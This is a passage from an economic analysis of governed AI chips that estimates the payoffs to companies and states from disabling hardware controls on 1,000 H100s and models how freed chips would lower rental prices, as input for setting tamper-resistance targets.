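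Figures like DeepSeek's are relevant only for attackers who cannot rent chips, or whom renting doesn't suit, so they don't justify multiplying every security target by six. A designer who wants to know whether the market rate is too low should first ask who those attackers are and how many chips they hold, and then ask how profitable AI has become.

### Three attackers with 1,000 H100s

Three hypothetical holders each have 1,000 governed H100s that cannot run until someone disables their controls. Each holder can use the chips for 80% of the year and would pay $0.60 an hour to run each chip.

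The first is a company that can rent chips. It expects to earn $5 from each hour of use, or $35,040 a year per chip. Without the freed chips, it would sign a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour, which costs $20,586 per chip, including idle hours. Running the freed chips would cost $5,256 each for the year. Tampering therefore saves it $15,330 per chip, or $15.3 million for the fleet.

The second company has the same work, but export rules bar it from renting so many chips. If it has no substitute, tampering gains it everything the chips earn after running costs, which is $35,040 − $5,256 = $29,784 per chip, or $29.8 million for the fleet. If it can rent through a front company at $3.53 an hour, the rent would be $30,879 per chip. It would pay that because each chip earns more than the rent, so tampering saves it the rent minus running costs, or $25.6 million for the fleet.

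Doubling the value of the work to $10 an hour separates the cases further.

| Holder of the 1,000 chips | Gain in a year at $5 per hour of use | Gain in a year at $10 per hour of use |
|---|---|---|
| Company free to rent | $15.3 million | $15.3 million |
| Barred company that can use a front | $25.6 million | $25.6 million |
| Barred company with no substitute | $29.8 million | $64.8 million |
| State that wants secrecy | No market figure | No market figure |

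If tampering with the whole fleet cost $20 million, the mechanism would be strong enough against the first company but too weak against the second. In practice, the first company would need to save more than $15.3 million minus the cost of tampering, because tampering would also risk prosecution, which it could avoid by signing a contract. The second company may already be breaking the law by holding the chips.

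The third holder is a state that wants to train or run a model without any other government finding out. It could afford to rent, and providers might accept it through an intermediary, but a foreign provider's billing records would leave evidence of the work. At $2.35 per chip per hour, renting all 1,000 chips for a month would cost about $1.7 million. That figure doesn't measure the military or strategic value of a better way to break codes or find submarines, so it sets no upper limit on what the state would pay.

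A state should not spend more on tampering than it would cost to get ungoverned chips in secret, so the price of these substitutes may still limit what it would pay. At about $31,250 for each H100 with its share of the equipment, 1,000 of them would cost $31 million on the open market. If smugglers charged five to six times as much, as they do in China for the newest Nvidia servers, the total would be $156 million to $188 million. This limit disappears once every advanced chip on sale has a governance mechanism, because the only ungoverned chips left to smuggle would be old ones.

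The strategic payoff to a state has no market price, but it is still finite. In a month at 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s can do about 10²⁴ operations, enough to train BLOOM once and most of the way through a second time. A model like that would not give a state much in 2026. The strategic payoff probably rises steeply with the size of the fleet, and for 1,000 chips it could be smaller than the second company's commercial payoff. Ansari's weaker standard for states requires only that tampering leave evidence, so it can be applied without putting a dollar value on the strategic payoff.

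### When freed chips lower the rate

These sums assume that the market rate stays the same however many chips the attackers free. A thousand chips would be too few to affect it. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six.

The effect of a larger number of freed chips on the rental price depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Let *e* be the percentage by which customers increase their use when the price falls by 1%. If freed chips add a share *q* to the supply, the price falls by roughly *q* ÷ *e*. The value of *e* used here is 0.5, a guess based on SemiAnalysis's description of demand as relatively inelastic for now.

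| Chips freed | Addition to 16 million | Fall in the market rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 1.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.25% | 12.5% |

The world's stock of accelerators roughly tripled in 2025 and may do so again in 2026, which would make each of these falls about a third as large. But most accelerators never reach the open rental market, because their owners use them or have committed them to long contracts. If only a tenth of the 16 million are available to new renters, 100,000 freed chips would lower the rate by 12.5% until contracts adjusted.

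A fall of that size would cut the rate from $2.35 to $2.06 and a chip's yearly net rent by 18%, from $11,213 to $9,154. This could happen even if the attackers didn't rent out the chips. If a company frees 100,000 chips for its own use and stops renting the same number, the chips it stops renting become available to other customers.

The effect would be stronger in a closed market with a smaller stock of chips, such as China's. The first group to free its chips would still earn the old rate for as long as it kept the method to itself, but anyone who bought the method later would be selling into a market the first group had already filled.
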